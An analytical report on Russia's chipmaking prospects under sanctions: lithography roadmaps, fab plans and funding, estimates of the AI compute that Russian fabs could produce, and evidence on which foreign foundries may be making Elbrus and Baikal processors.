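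Scientists at the Russian Academy of Sciences hope to speed up this slow progress with extreme ultraviolet light. Lee and Kuo describe a plan from the academy's Institute for Physics of Microstructures in *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development*. Its machines would use a wavelength of 11.2 nm, compared with 13.5 nm in ASML's. A prototype for 40 nm chips would come in 2026–2028. A machine for 28 nm chips, extendable to 14 nm, would follow in 2029–2032, and one for nodes below 10 nm in 2033–2036. The light would come from xenon plasma, which dirties the mirrors less than the tin droplets in ASML's machines. The short wavelength could also let a fab print fine patterns in a single exposure.

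Even if it arrived on schedule, the first of these machines would be a research instrument. It would expose a field of 3 by 3 mm, while a large accelerator die covers hundreds of square millimetres. It would process a little over five wafers an hour. Running nonstop at five an hour, it would print 3,600 layers a month, enough for about 120 finished wafers if each chip had 30 layers. The later machines would be fast enough for a factory, but the change of wavelength requires new mirrors, light sources and photoresist, none of which ASML's suppliers make. Lee and Kuo find no evidence that Russia can mass-produce the mirrors or a sufficiently powerful light source.

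### Everything else a fab needs

A Russian fab with Russian lithography would still depend on imports. Evertiq reports that local factories can supply only 12% of the roughly 400 types of tool that Russian chipmakers use, and that sanctions have raised equipment costs by 40% to 50%, since much of the equipment has to be smuggled in. Leonid Drobyshevich, a technology expert quoted by CNews, says that Fab-200 will depend on outside servicing for its foreign machines and on supplies of spare parts, silicon wafers, photoresist, gases and ultra-pure chemicals. Such a plant is less vulnerable in one respect, because it uses old machines that have a large second-hand market. But the plant uses up photoresist and gases continuously, so a government that could cut them off would hurt production much faster than one that only blocked new machines.

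The government has tried to fill these gaps. It set aside more than 240 billion roubles, about $2.5 billion, for 110 projects to replace foreign equipment by 2030. www1.ru's *Replaces Import* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the ministry invited bids worth nearly 7 billion roubles for five more kinds of tool, including one that lays down aluminium wiring and one that measures how well layers line up. By January 2026, however, the toolmaking programme was 33.1 billion roubles short of its planned funding, the ministry told CNews.

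*Застряли в начале 2000-х* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT relaying a report from the Chinese site MyDrivers, reports that the ministry then ended a project to make 150 mm silicon wafers after the contractor failed to deliver, and dropped an 835-million-rouble equipment project as unjustified. In July 2026, an Element research institute began paying its staff late, and some left. These details are second-hand, but they fit the shortfall the ministry has acknowledged.

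Design software is another bottleneck. Russian engineers use programs from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, which stopped supporting Russian customers after 2022. CNews' *В России создадут САПР для проектирования чипов 28 нм* (2026) reports that the first stage of a Russian replacement for designing 28 nm chips should finish at the end of 2026. The second stage should start about then, and the third in 2029. Even the software for 90 nm chips, which developers intend to adapt to NM-Tech's and Mikron's processes, was unfinished in July.

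### Official targets and what followed

After the invasion of Ukraine, Russian officials planned for much faster progress. Tom's Hardware gave the date for domestic 28 nm production as 2030 in *Russian Government's New Semiconductor Plan* and as 2027 in *Russia Aims to Mass Produce 28nm Chips by 2027, 14nm by 2030*. The second article puts the cost at 3.19 trillion roubles by 2030. In October 2023 the ministry presented a roadmap with 28 nm in 2028, according to IntelliNews' *Russia revs up microchip production*. A target of 65 nm in 2026 was also presented at that year's industry forum, according to www1.ru's *Development of Software for Designing 28 Nm Processors to Begin in Russia* (2024).

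The government may have set such dates because it still expected to buy advanced equipment from the world's leading makers. Tom's Hardware's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry* uses this to explain why a plan made a year later was more modest, aiming only for lithography machines capable of 65 or 90 nm by 2030. The newest dates come from Dexter's June 2026 report and from the merged company's draft strategy, summarised in *В России появится завод по производству 14-нанометровых процессоров*.

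| Plan | Target | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After the invasion (Tom's Hardware) | 28 nm by 2027, 14 nm by 2030 | 28 nm plant under construction |
| October 2023 (IntelliNews) | 28 nm by 2028, 14 nm by 2030 | 28 nm plant under construction |
| 2023 forum (www1.ru) | 65 nm in 2026 | 90 nm still the finest in series |
| July 2024 (www1.ru) | Mikron at 65 nm by 2028 | Mikron at 90 nm |
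| 2024 (Tom's Hardware) | Russian lithography for 65 or 90 nm by 2030 | 130 nm prototype awaiting tests |
| Roadmap as of 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | 90 nm by the end of 2025 | Mikron makes 90 nm chips, on foreign machines |
| June 2026 (Dexter) | 55–40 nm first, 28 nm five years later | Not begun production |
| Draft strategy, 2026 (*В России появится завод*) | 14 nm plant by 2036 | Preparation to start in 2027 |

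In October 2023, Russia officially expected to reach 28 nm in about five years and 14 nm in about seven. Three years later, it still expects 28 nm to take about five years, and 14 nm is now ten years away. ZNTC has a better record. In 2025 it expected to finish its 130 nm machine in 2026, and it had a prototype by August of that year. The rest of the world had this technology more than twenty years ago, and ZNTC had a steady customer in the ministry. Russian engineers can evidently meet a realistic deadline, but the dates for 28 nm and 14 nm depended on machines that nobody had agreed to sell them.

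### The United Microelectronics Company

The government is responding by consolidating the industry under a presidential decree. The new United Microelectronics Company will take in Element, NM-Tech and eventually Angstrem. In January 2026 CNews reported a plan to spend 1 trillion roubles by 2030 on a complete production chain, including a fab for 28 nm and below. Sberbank would supply a quarter of the money. CNews's sources expected the new company to be run by Denis Frolov, who already heads NM-Tech and owns the processor designer Baikal Electronics.

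Sberbank sent the government a draft strategy in September. It raised total planned investment slightly, to 1.101 trillion roubles (about $15 billion), but extended the period to 2036. The annual figures published by CNews add up to 770 billion roubles by 2030, almost a quarter less than in the January plan for the same years. Sberbank would contribute 216 billion of the total and the state the rest. Nearly all the money, 1.031 trillion, would go into production, with 50 billion for chip design.

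An industry source told CNews that a 14 nm plant for 300 mm wafers could cost around $10 billion. That would use about 70% of the production budget, and the company also has to finish NM-Tech's plants and build others. Nobody outside the project seems sure whether the 14 nm plant is a new site or an extension of Fab-300.

The company plans to make its money from less demanding products. It wants 80% of the Russian market for military and other special-purpose chips and 65% of the market for power components, and lists computing equipment only as a possible later business. In the best of three scenarios, its revenue between 2026 and 2036 would total 2.569 trillion roubles, according to CNews' *Россия заработает 2,56 триллиона на своих чипах* (2026). In the worst, it would be almost a trillion roubles lower. The best scenario requires the company's fabs to run at 90% of capacity. It caps the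 price of a 300 mm wafer at 700,000 roubles for civilian customers and 1.98 million, nearly three times as much, for defence orders.

People who have seen the strategy told CNews it was logical and well prepared, but most of the people CNews spoke to saw funding as the main obstacle. A levy on electronics, which the government began collecting in September 2026, will not cover the whole cost, and the state budget is in deficit. Alexander Timoshenko, head of the technology company Троичные технологии, called the project an attempt to catch a train that has already left. He expects it to turn into an endless construction site unless a miracle happens within five to seven years.

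### Can Russia become self-sufficient?

According to the case for self-sufficiency, a government cut off from foreign chips will pay to make its own. Russia has done so, and the spending is likely to succeed in some areas. The ministry expects that by 2036 Russia will design and make most important types of military electronics with its own tools and materials. CNews's list of these types includes microcontrollers, power transistors, radar components and light sensors, but no central or graphics processors.

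The ministry's goal for 2036 is for Russia to design and package industrial processors, including graphics processors, while foreign fabs make the silicon. It has the same goal for memory, and its plans for consumer chips are no more ambitious. Shpak, who presented the plan in September 2026, said that Russia's level of investment would not let it compete across the whole of electronics. He urged companies to concentrate on narrow segments where they are already strong, according to Vedomosti's *Минпромторг предложил сосредоточиться на узких сегментах микроэлектроники* (2026). The ministry has an incentive to sound optimistic about domestic chips, so its admission that it expects to rely on foreign fabs for another decade is stronger evidence than an outside critic's forecast.

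The ministry's document is also hard to reconcile with Sberbank's planned 14 nm plant, which could make processors. Either the ministry does not expect the plant to produce them in quantity by 2036, or nobody has reconciled the two documents. The ministry's version is more consistent with the record.

To progress faster, Russia would need a foreign supplier to sell it a complete 28 nm line, install it, and provide parts, resist and service for years. Besides lithography machines, the plant would need matching tools to deposit, etch and measure each layer, and engineers would have to tune hundreds of separate operations until enough of the chips worked. Smugglers can bring in a used ASML scanner, but bringing in several hundred matched machines and the people who know how to run them would be much harder. China is the most plausible supplier, so the speed of Russia's progress depends partly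 on Beijing, even if the fab is Russian.

Konstantin Trushkin, deputy director of the Elbrus processor designer MCST, told an interviewer that he expects the first Russian 28 nm fabs between 2028 and 2030, Notebookcheck reports. Given the newer official timetable, 2031 is a more likely earliest date. Even if Trushkin is right, Russia would only then be able to make chips at home with the process TSMC was already using for Russian designers before the invasion.

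## How much AI compute those factories could yield

A fab that makes chips for bank cards can in principle make AI accelerators too, because its machines print whatever pattern is on the mask. The difficulty is making enough of them. In the most generous case, NM-Tech's plant for 200 mm wafers could produce about 36,000 H100-equivalents a year, roughly the AI compute the world adds in a day. That is before accounting for packaging and slow connections, which would probably cut the total to a few thousand. These figures are this report's own estimates, and the working is below.

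### An estimate for the most generous case

The calculation counts the working chips a fab could make and compares each of them with an H100:

*H100-equivalents a year* = *wafers a year* × *working dies per wafer* × (*transistors per die* × *clock speed*) ÷ (*the same product for an H100*)

A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. Multiplying its transistor count by its clock speed gives a rough measure of how much arithmetic it could do if its designers used each transistor as well as Nvidia does in the H100.

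At full capacity, which NM-Tech expects in 2028, the plant would process 15,000 wafers a month, or 180,000 a year. A 200 mm wafer holds about 79 dies of 300 mm², according to the usual approximation, which allows for partial dies lost at the edge. If every wafer were used for accelerators made at 90 nm, a process the company is still developing, and half the dies worked, the plant would produce about 7.1 million accelerators a year.

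Nvidia's G80, a 2006 graphics chip, shows what engineers could do at 90 nm. It had 681 million transistors on 484 mm², so a 300 mm² die of the same density would hold 422 million. The G80's arithmetic units ran at 1.35 GHz. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM on specialised AI chips, lists its clock speed as 1.4 GHz. Measured by transistor count times clock speed, one Russian die would equal about 1/197 of an H100, and 7.1 million dies would equal about 36,000 H100s.

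A year's output of these chips would draw up to about 680 megawatts. This assumes 96 watts per chip, scaled down for the smaller die from the maximum of about 155 watts drawn by a graphics card with a G80. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). After three years of production, the Russian chips would need about 2 gigawatts.

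The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Basis | Alternative | H100-equivalents a year with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm wafers a month | 15,000 | Draft national programme | 8,000, Russia's estimated present output | 19,000 |
| Die area | 300 mm² | Assumption | 100 mm², with the same density of defects | 65,000 |
| Share of dies that work | 50% | Assumption | 5% | 3,600 |
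| Process | 90 nm | NM-Tech's next step | 130 nm, its finest today | 12,000 |
| Clock speed of the Russian chip | 1.35 GHz | The G80's arithmetic units | 0.575 GHz, the rest of the G80 | 15,000 |
| Clock speed of the H100 | 1.4 GHz | *Defying Moore* | 1.8 GHz, the fastest version | 28,000 |

The share of working dies is the least certain input. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a 28 nm AI chip, assumes that 75% of its 520 mm² dies would work, or 55% to 60% on a conservative view. Those figures imply about 0.06 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre, at which 71% to 85% of the Russian dies would work. Half would work at 0.23 defects per square centimetre, and only 5% at one, a rate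 that would not be surprising in a plant whose process is still being refined. Designers can reduce the loss by adding spare arithmetic units and switching off the faulty ones.

Smaller dies raise the total because each defect ruins less silicon. But the plant would then produce 38 million chips a year, all of which would need packaging and connecting.

The formula also makes the generous assumption that a 90 nm chip could use its transistors as efficiently as an H100. The G80 was much less efficient. It performed about 346 billion 32-bit operations a second, and a year's output of 300 mm² dies with the same performance per square millimetre would equal only 1,500 H100s. Most of the difference comes from design. The H100 has circuits built for multiplying matrices, and it works with 16-bit numbers, which need much smaller multipliers. A Russian designer could copy both ideas, so 36,000 H100s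 is a better upper estimate than 1,500, but reaching it would take a very good design team.

### Memory, links and packages

An H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Russia cannot make. This matters less because each Russian chip would have its own ordinary memory. The G80 could move 86 gigabytes a second to and from its memory chips, so 197 chips with the same connection could together move 17 terabytes a second, several times as much as an H100.

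Part of that advantage would disappear in use. An accelerator saves trips to external memory by keeping numbers on the chip and reusing them, but a small 90 nm die has room for very few. At 45 nm, fetching two numbers from off-chip memory takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to *The Price of Remembering* (2026). A finer process does little to reduce the energy used to reach memory. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models, compares two process nodes and finds that reaching external memory through a conventional interface takes the same energy at both, and that the improvement came from HBM.

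The memory would also have to come from abroad. A G80 card carried 12 memory chips, so 7.1 million accelerators built the same way would need about 85 million. Ordinary memory is a mass-market product and much easier to obtain than HBM, but an order that large would be hard to hide.

Connecting the chips is a harder problem. Inside an H100, data travel a few millimetres along microscopic wires. If about 200 chips share the same work, much of that data has to cross circuit boards and cables. When engineers divide a large matrix multiplication into equal square blocks, the total data exchanged also rises with the square root of the number of chips, so 200 times as many chips exchange about 14 times as much data.

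The G80 used the first generation of PCI Express, a standard connection between a computer and its cards. The fourth generation is eight times faster, and Nvidia's own link, NVLink, is more than ten times faster than that, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Each Russian chip would therefore have about one-eightieth of the connection speed of an Nvidia accelerator. Two hundred Russian chips together would have 2.5 times the capacity of one NVLink connection but would have to carry 14 times the traffic. The slow connections would hinder training one large model much more than jobs that split into independent pieces, such as running many copies of a small model.

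Packaging would limit output more than the fab would. ZNTC, the developer of Russia's lithography machines, planned to open a packaging line in February 2026 that could handle up to 100,000 chips a month, www1.ru reports. The line takes 200 mm wafers and offers packages with up to 8,000 contacts and a heat spreader, so it is technically suitable for accelerators. But in the generous case, the fab would send it almost 600,000 working dies a month. Even if the line packaged nothing else, it would finish at most 1.2 million accelerators a year, equivalent to about 6,100 H100s. Angstrem, MCST, NM-Tech and Milandr are also likely customers, since the line has run test batches for them.

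This limit may not last, because a packaging line is cheaper and quicker to build than a fab. NM-Tech could also send its dies abroad for packaging. Russian companies have only about 6% of the packaging market, and most of the work already goes to foreign firms, according to www1.ru. But packaging the dies abroad would let foreign governments block the chips, which a domestic accelerator is supposed to prevent.

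Making the 1.2 million dies would use about 2,500 of the plant's 15,000 wafers a month. That would raise the monthly shortage implied by Lapotko's figures from 7,000 wafers to 9,500, and using all 15,000 would raise it to 22,000. The government might accept the smaller increase for a secret programme, but it would be very unlikely to accept the larger one.

If the packaging line worked only on accelerators and slow links left the chips idle half the time, Russia would produce about 3,000 H100-equivalents a year. Smugglers could supply as much with fewer than 400 servers of eight H100s each. The Russian chips would draw about 115 megawatts, while modern hardware would need about 3 megawatts for the same compute, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion.

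Three thousand H100-equivalents would still be enough for a useful national research facility. In theory, they could train a model to the European threshold of 10^25 operations in three or four months, though 1.2 million chips would have to work together on it without constant failures. The amount is tiny by the AI industry's standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

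The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The generous case, with no allowance for packaging or links, would add 0.24% to that stock in a year. According to a July 2026 New York Times report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, the world's stock of about 20 million AI chips would double roughly every nine months. If computing power grows at the same pace from the January level, the world adds about 38,000 H100-equivalents a day.

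### Why old chips cost more to run

A transistor switches by charging and discharging a tiny capacitance, which takes energy proportional to *CV*², where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance and can usually run at a lower voltage, so each operation uses less energy.

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compiles data on manufacturing processes from 250 nm to 16 nm. Between 90 and 16 nm, capacitance fell by a factor of about 5.6, in line with the node labels. The standard voltage fell only from 1.0 to 0.8 volts, which reduces energy by another factor of 1.6 because energy depends on the square of voltage. Together, these changes cut the energy per operation almost ninefold. Scaling figures in *Defying Moore* imply another threefold cut between 16 and 5 nm. A 90 nm chip should therefore need about 26 times as much energy as a 5 nm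 chip for the same arithmetic.

A separate estimate based on the G80 gives a similar answer. In the generous case, the Russian chips would draw 19 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. All the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks would draw just over 10 gigawatts, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Russian chips would therefore need nearly 30 times as much power for the same compute.

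In April 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a model that estimated the cost of such differences in dollars. The model became an influential argument for controlling chips. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) summarised its finding that, over a three-year life, chips made at 16 nm or below are at least ten times more cost-effective than similar chips made with old technology.

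The model starts with the price a foundry charges per wafer. CSET divided the investment in each of TSMC's large fabs by the number of wafers the fab could process in a year, then fitted a trend over time to estimate the capital invested per wafer of annual capacity at each node. It depreciated that capital by about 25% a year. Because depreciation made up about a quarter of TSMC's revenue, CSET multiplied the yearly depreciation by roughly four to get a wafer price. This gave $16,988 at 5 nm and $3,984 at 16 or 12 nm.

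CSET then divided the wafer price among the chips on the wafer, assuming a large processor with 90.7 billion transistors, somewhat more than an H100. Each chip would cost $238 to make at 5 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $331 at 16 or 12 nm, according to 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*. The older node's cheaper wafers almost make up for its larger chips. The cost of electricity to run the chips differs much more. CSET concluded that energy costs make older AI chips unaffordable for cutting-edge work and raise overall costs and delays at least tenfold.

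At 90 nm, even the silicon is expensive. One H100-equivalent would take five 200 mm wafers, which have the same area as 2.2 300 mm wafers. Khazraee and colleagues put the cost of a 300 mm wafer at 90 nm at $3,200 in late 2016, so the silicon would cost about $7,000. Running the hardware continuously for three years would take almost 500 megawatt-hours, which would cost $25,000 at an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Modern hardware would do the same work with about $900 of electricity.

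In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, the semiconductor cost analyst Jones (2020) criticised CSET's model. TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years and buildings over ten, so by 2020 it had long since written off its 90 nm machines, and no node was losing 25% of its value a year. CSET also assumed that TSMC's profit margins were the same at every node, but they differ. Jones found CSET's prices too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, but by less than a factor of ten. Correcting both would make old chips look worse and so strengthen CSET's conclusion.

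Cost is a weaker barrier for a state than for a company. On these assumptions, silicon and three years of electricity for the full 36,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding memory, boards and cooling. The Russian government has already spent more than that on the plant. The government could afford to run chips that no commercial data centre would accept. The number of chips and the difficulty of connecting them are therefore better reasons than cost to doubt the project.

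### Can better design make up for an old process?

Some engineers argue that the industry overrates new manufacturing processes. *Defying Moore* makes this case with Galileo, a 12 nm AI chip design. Galileo omits circuits that graphics processors have but AI rarely needs, and it moves data between its cores more efficiently. In simulation, a 498 mm² version ran a standard set of AI tasks 2.2 times as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 in training and 2.5 times as fast in inference (running finished models). An 830 mm² version was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 in training and 1.4 times as fast in inference.

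According to the article, accelerators spend much of their time waiting for memory, and a finer process does not shorten that wait. Its model divides a job's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays. For a large language model, it attributes 64% of the time to arithmetic and 26% to bandwidth. Moving from 12 to 3 nm speeds up the arithmetic 14.5 times but does not speed up the bandwidth part, so the whole job runs at most 2.9 times as fast.

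Comparing only peak arithmetic gives a much larger gap. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) used software to search for the best chip design at each node. Its 3 nm design was 48 times as fast as its 28 nm design and took up less than a fifth of the area. It also drew about 14 times the power, so its speed per watt was only about 3.5 times as high.

Galileo is a simulation that assumes two to four stacks of HBM per chip. The comparison covers training on a single machine and leaves out the difficulty of connecting thousands of machines. A Chinese company with access to a 12 nm foundry and HBM might meet those conditions, but NM-Tech would not.

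At 12 nm, the speed of the chip is mostly limited by how fast it gets data from memory, but at 90 nm arithmetic is the bottleneck again. By the scaling factors in *Moonwalk* and *Defying Moore*, a 12 nm process fits about 39 times as many transistors into the same area as a 90 nm one. Galileo's clock is also 1.8 times as fast as the G80's, so arithmetic on a 90 nm die of the same size would be about 70 times slower. In the article's model, the language-model job would then take about 45 times as long.

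Galileo's design would not raise the earlier estimate either. Scaled to 90 nm with the same factors, it would give the Russian plant about 22,000 H100-equivalents a year, measured by peak speed, compared with 36,000 from the formula, which already assumes a design as efficient as Nvidia's. Galileo might keep its arithmetic units busier than an H100 does, but that would add only tens of per cent.

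Khazraee and colleagues make a different case for old nodes in their study of ASIC clouds, which are data centres full of chips built for a single task. A set of masks costs $5.7 million at 16 nm and $560,000 at 90 nm. A chip specialised for one task can also be so much better than a general-purpose one that it keeps its advantage even when made on an old process. Their 250 nm chip for Bitcoin mining cut the total cost of the work to a twelfth of the cost on a graphics card. They conclude that the newest node pays off only for very large operations.

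Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to divide among chips, since each chip can work alone with almost no memory. By contrast, the same study's deep-learning designs used large blocks of circuitry that had to run at about 600 MHz to answer users quickly enough, and no process older than 40 nm could meet that requirement. A state that trained models or processed stored images would not need quick answers, so the study does not rule out 90 nm chips for AI. But even at 40 nm, each deep-learning operation used seven times as much electricity as at 16 nm.

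*Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) addresses the memory problem directly with Sunrise, a 40 nm chip that replaces the usual on-chip memory, SRAM, with denser DRAM. The paper puts Sunrise's cost at $0.43 per trillion operations a second, compared with $0.66 for a 7 nm competitor, although the competitor's figure is based on an estimated die cost. Copying Sunrise would require a supply of DRAM and a way to join it closely to the processor.

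*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* goes further and proposes building a model's parameters permanently into the circuits, so that the chip never has to fetch them. A 28 nm die of 520 mm² would hold a model with 1.1 billion parameters and cost $64 to $77 complete. At 90 nm the same model would need about 18 dies of 300 mm². Nobody could update the model once the chips were made. The design might suit a fixed task such as recognising objects in a camera image, for which a much smaller model would do, but it would not help with training.

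A working 28 nm fab would raise the estimate far more than any of these designs. The same silicon area would hold about ten times as many transistors as at 90 nm, which would raise the on-paper figure from 36,000 to about 380,000 H100-equivalents a year even with no increase in clock speed. Each operation would use about a quarter as much energy. Packaging, memory and links would remain serious obstacles, but the output would no longer be negligible. NM-Tech is already building a plant for that node.

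## Russian processor designs made in foreign factories

Russian designers do not have to wait for NM-Tech's 28 nm plant if a foreign foundry will take their orders. TSMC made their processors until 2022. Small batches of Russian-designed chips have since reached Russia again, but nobody has disclosed which factory made them. These chips are ordinary processors, not AI accelerators, and several thousand of them together can do about as much AI arithmetic as one server of H100s. Baikal Electronics is also developing two AI accelerators, but no chips of either design have been made yet.

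### What the existing chips can do

The Elbrus and Baikal processors are CPUs, not accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm starts shipments of AI systems based on homegrown CPUs* describes an AI server from the Russian company Graviton with two 48-core processors, probably Baikal-S chips, and room for eight accelerators. Tom's Hardware concluded from the advertised performance that the accelerators would be Nvidia H100s. These American chips would do almost all the AI arithmetic, with the Russian CPUs managing the machine.

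| Chip | Designer | Main use | Process at TSMC before 2022 | Known numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbrus-16S | MCST | Servers | 16 nm | "Thousands" reported in June 2026 |
| Baikal-M | Baikal Electronics | Office computers, cash machines | 28 nm | About 150,000 seized in Taiwan |
| Baikal-S | Baikal Electronics | Servers | 16 nm | Order for 15,000 cancelled; about 1,000 arrived in November 2024 |

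Baikal had sold 85,000 processors in total by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Baikal has produced 85,000 of its CPUs since 2012*. Most were Baikal-T chips, low-end parts for embedded and telecoms equipment. In 2021 the company planned to reach 600,000 a year by 2025, according to CNews' *Спецпроцессоры «Байкал» для ИИ на замену Nvidia появятся в продаже* (2026).

Its newest product, the Baikal-U, is a microcontroller, a small chip that controls a single device such as a water meter or a drone. It has 192 kilobytes of working memory and three cores that run at up to 200 MHz, according to CNews' *«Байкал Электроникс» за год поставит в Россию миллион своих новых чипов* (2026). Its production history is useful evidence about foundries, although the chip itself is not relevant to large AI models.

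The Elbrus-16S is the fastest of these chips. Konstantin Trushkin of MCST gives its speed as 1.5 trillion operations a second in a company presentation, *Создание решений на платформе Эльбрус и ОС Нейтрино*. This is evidently its speed in 32-bit arithmetic. Trushkin lists 192 billion and 96 billion operations a second for the two-core Elbrus-2S3, which fits the usual halving of speed from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic. With eight times as many cores at the same clock speed, the Elbrus-16S would reach 1.5 trillion only at the 32-bit rate.

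An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about as many as 670 Elbrus-16S chips. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, the reported supply would equal 3 to 14 H100s. Five thousand chips would equal 7.5 H100s, slightly less than one standard eight-accelerator server.

The gap is smaller in the 64-bit arithmetic used for scientific computing. Tom's Hardware lists the H100 at 60 trillion of these operations a second. About 80 Elbrus-16S chips would match that, and 5,000 would equal some 60 H100s. MCST's processors could therefore contribute modestly to weapons simulation or weather forecasting, but they would add almost nothing to Russia's AI capacity.

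### Moving a design to another foundry

Engineers first describe a processor's logic in a specialised programming language, without reference to any factory. Software then translates the description into millions of small standard circuits from a library that the foundry supplies for one manufacturing process. The engineers place these circuits, route the wires between them and check that signals arrive on time. The connections to memory and other chips are harder to design, because they contain analogue circuits tuned to the electrical behaviour of one process. The foundry can make masks and test wafers only after this work is finished.

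A Russian company that leaves TSMC can keep a processor's logical description but has to redo nearly all the design work that follows. Market participants estimate that moving one processor costs 1 billion roubles (about $14 million) or more, according to Telegraf.news' *В РФ признали успешным эксперимент по сборке российских процессоров и закрыли производство*. Spread over 5,000 chips, that would add at least 200,000 roubles (about $2,800) to the cost of each. The expense would be hard to justify for a commercial company, though perhaps not for a defence ministry.

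MCST has one advantage over Baikal Electronics because it uses its own architecture, which needs no licence. Baikal's planned server processor, the Baikal-S2, would have 128 Arm cores that the company can no longer license. Baikal Electronics' *Baikal-S2* also specifies a 6 nm process, far finer than any the company had used before.

### Who made the new batches?

The main evidence for renewed Elbrus production is CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026). Four unnamed people, two at electronics manufacturers and two in the management of chip companies, told the site that MCST had resumed production and deliveries. One spoke of "thousands" of Elbrus-16S chips and dozens of Elbrus-2S3s. The sources believed the factory was in a "friendly country", the Russian term for a state that has not joined the sanctions on Russia. MCST did not confirm any of this.

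Other evidence supports the claim that chips have arrived. MCST has been offering processors to equipment makers since spring 2026. In July the Sitronics Group announced a prototype server with two Elbrus-16S chips, according to Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Powerful New Elbrus-16S Server*. But a prototype needs only a few processors, and old chips would work as well as new ones.

Old stock certainly existed. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said several finished batches of Baikal and Elbrus processors were stuck abroad because manufacturers would not ship them, according to TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S Processor Production Despite Sanctions* (2024). When about 1,000 Baikal-S chips reached Russia in November 2024, the deputy industry minister, Vasily Shpak, said recent deliveries included products previously held up by logistics.

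Exovera's *Sanctioned Russian Chipmaker Baikal Electronics May be Resurrecting with Chinese Help* argues that the 1,000 chips were more likely a trial run at a new foundry, because too much time had passed for them to be leftover stock, Taiwan's controls were strict, and another batch was due at the end of 2025. In January 2025 Baikal obtained a certificate of conformity that listed Russia as the chip's place of origin, though no Russian factory could have made it. A few months later the company advertised for a project manager with experience of production abroad and knowledge of export controls.

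These clues show that Baikal wanted a foreign manufacturer, but not that it had found one. Any seller needs the certificate, whether the chips are old or new. Tom's Hardware also reports that 85,000 processors had been sold by the end of 2024, and that TSMC made all of them before the 2022 sanctions. If that total includes the November batch, the batch was old stock.

A thousand chips is also a very small quantity. A 300 mm wafer holds about 90 dies of 600 mm², a plausible size for a large server processor. If half of them worked, 1,000 chips would take about 22 wafers, less than one of the 25-wafer boxes that fabs use. TSMC could have made that many chips before 2022 without starting mass production.

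The clock speed of the Graviton server's processors does not show whether TSMC or another factory made them. They run at 2 GHz instead of the Baikal-S's advertised 2.5 GHz, and Tom's Hardware suggested that a move to a different factory might explain the slower speed. But the TSMC version already had a base speed of 2 GHz and reached 2.5 GHz only in short bursts, according to AleksandarK's *48-Core Russian Baikal-S Processor Die Shots Appear*.

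Alternatively, TSMC may have made new chips without knowing the real customer. Tom's Hardware's *Despite restrictions, Russia allegedly finds new way to produce sanctioned 48-core Baikal-S* suggests that Baikal may have ordered through a proxy. This would have avoided the cost of a redesign, since TSMC could use the original layout. Using a proxy became harder in January 2025, when TSMC, according to Exovera, told Chinese customers that it would halt shipments of 16/14 nm-class chips unless a packaging company approved by the US government handled them. A proxy is therefore a better explanation for the Baikal-S chips of 2024 than for the Elbrus chips of 2026.

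If the Elbrus chips are new, they most likely came from China. Exovera lists the countries with fabs capable of 16 nm or finer, and all except China are close US allies or partners. It considers SMIC the most likely foundry because SMIC has had a 14 nm process since 2019. SMIC removed that process from the list of services on its website in March 2023, so it would not have been unusual for a customer to want discretion.

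New production seems more likely than not for Elbrus, while the Baikal-S batch is at least as likely to be old stock. In 2024 the industry ministry put Elbrus's designer, MCST, under outside management, reportedly because the Interior Ministry could not get processors for its servers. If MCST could have retrieved thousands of finished chips from abroad, it had strong reason to do so then. An order placed after the change of management could have produced chips by spring 2026, which matches CNews's account.

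The Baikal-U is stronger evidence that some foundry will work for Baikal. The company's plans for microcontrollers became known only in 2023, so the chips cannot be leftover TSMC stock. www1.ru's *Baikal to Supply 1.5 Million Baikal-U Chips Under 1 Billion Ruble Contract* (2026) reports that Baikal signed the contract in March 2026 and says production is probably in Asia. Under Taiwan's limits, a Taiwanese foundry could not legally make the Baikal-U, because it is a 32-bit chip running at 200 MHz. But microcontrollers do not need an advanced process, and a foundry willing to make them may still refuse to make a server processor.

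### What a Chinese foundry would risk

In CSET's model, a 16 nm wafer costs about $4,000, so the silicon for 5,000 Elbrus chips would cost less than $500,000. Even if a foundry charged ten times as much, the order would be a tiny share of the billions of dollars that a company such as SMIC earns in revenue each year.

The possible penalties are much larger. Urusov warned that Washington could extend its restrictions on Chinese chipmakers to older processes, from 16 nm upwards, which bring in much of their income. He expected the chipmakers to remember Huawei, which US sanctions had cut off from technology and customers. Exovera adds that SMIC's 14 nm line relies on lithography machines from ASML. The Dutch government strongly supports Ukraine and could further restrict ASML's business in China if there were proof that the company's machines were making processors for the Russian state.

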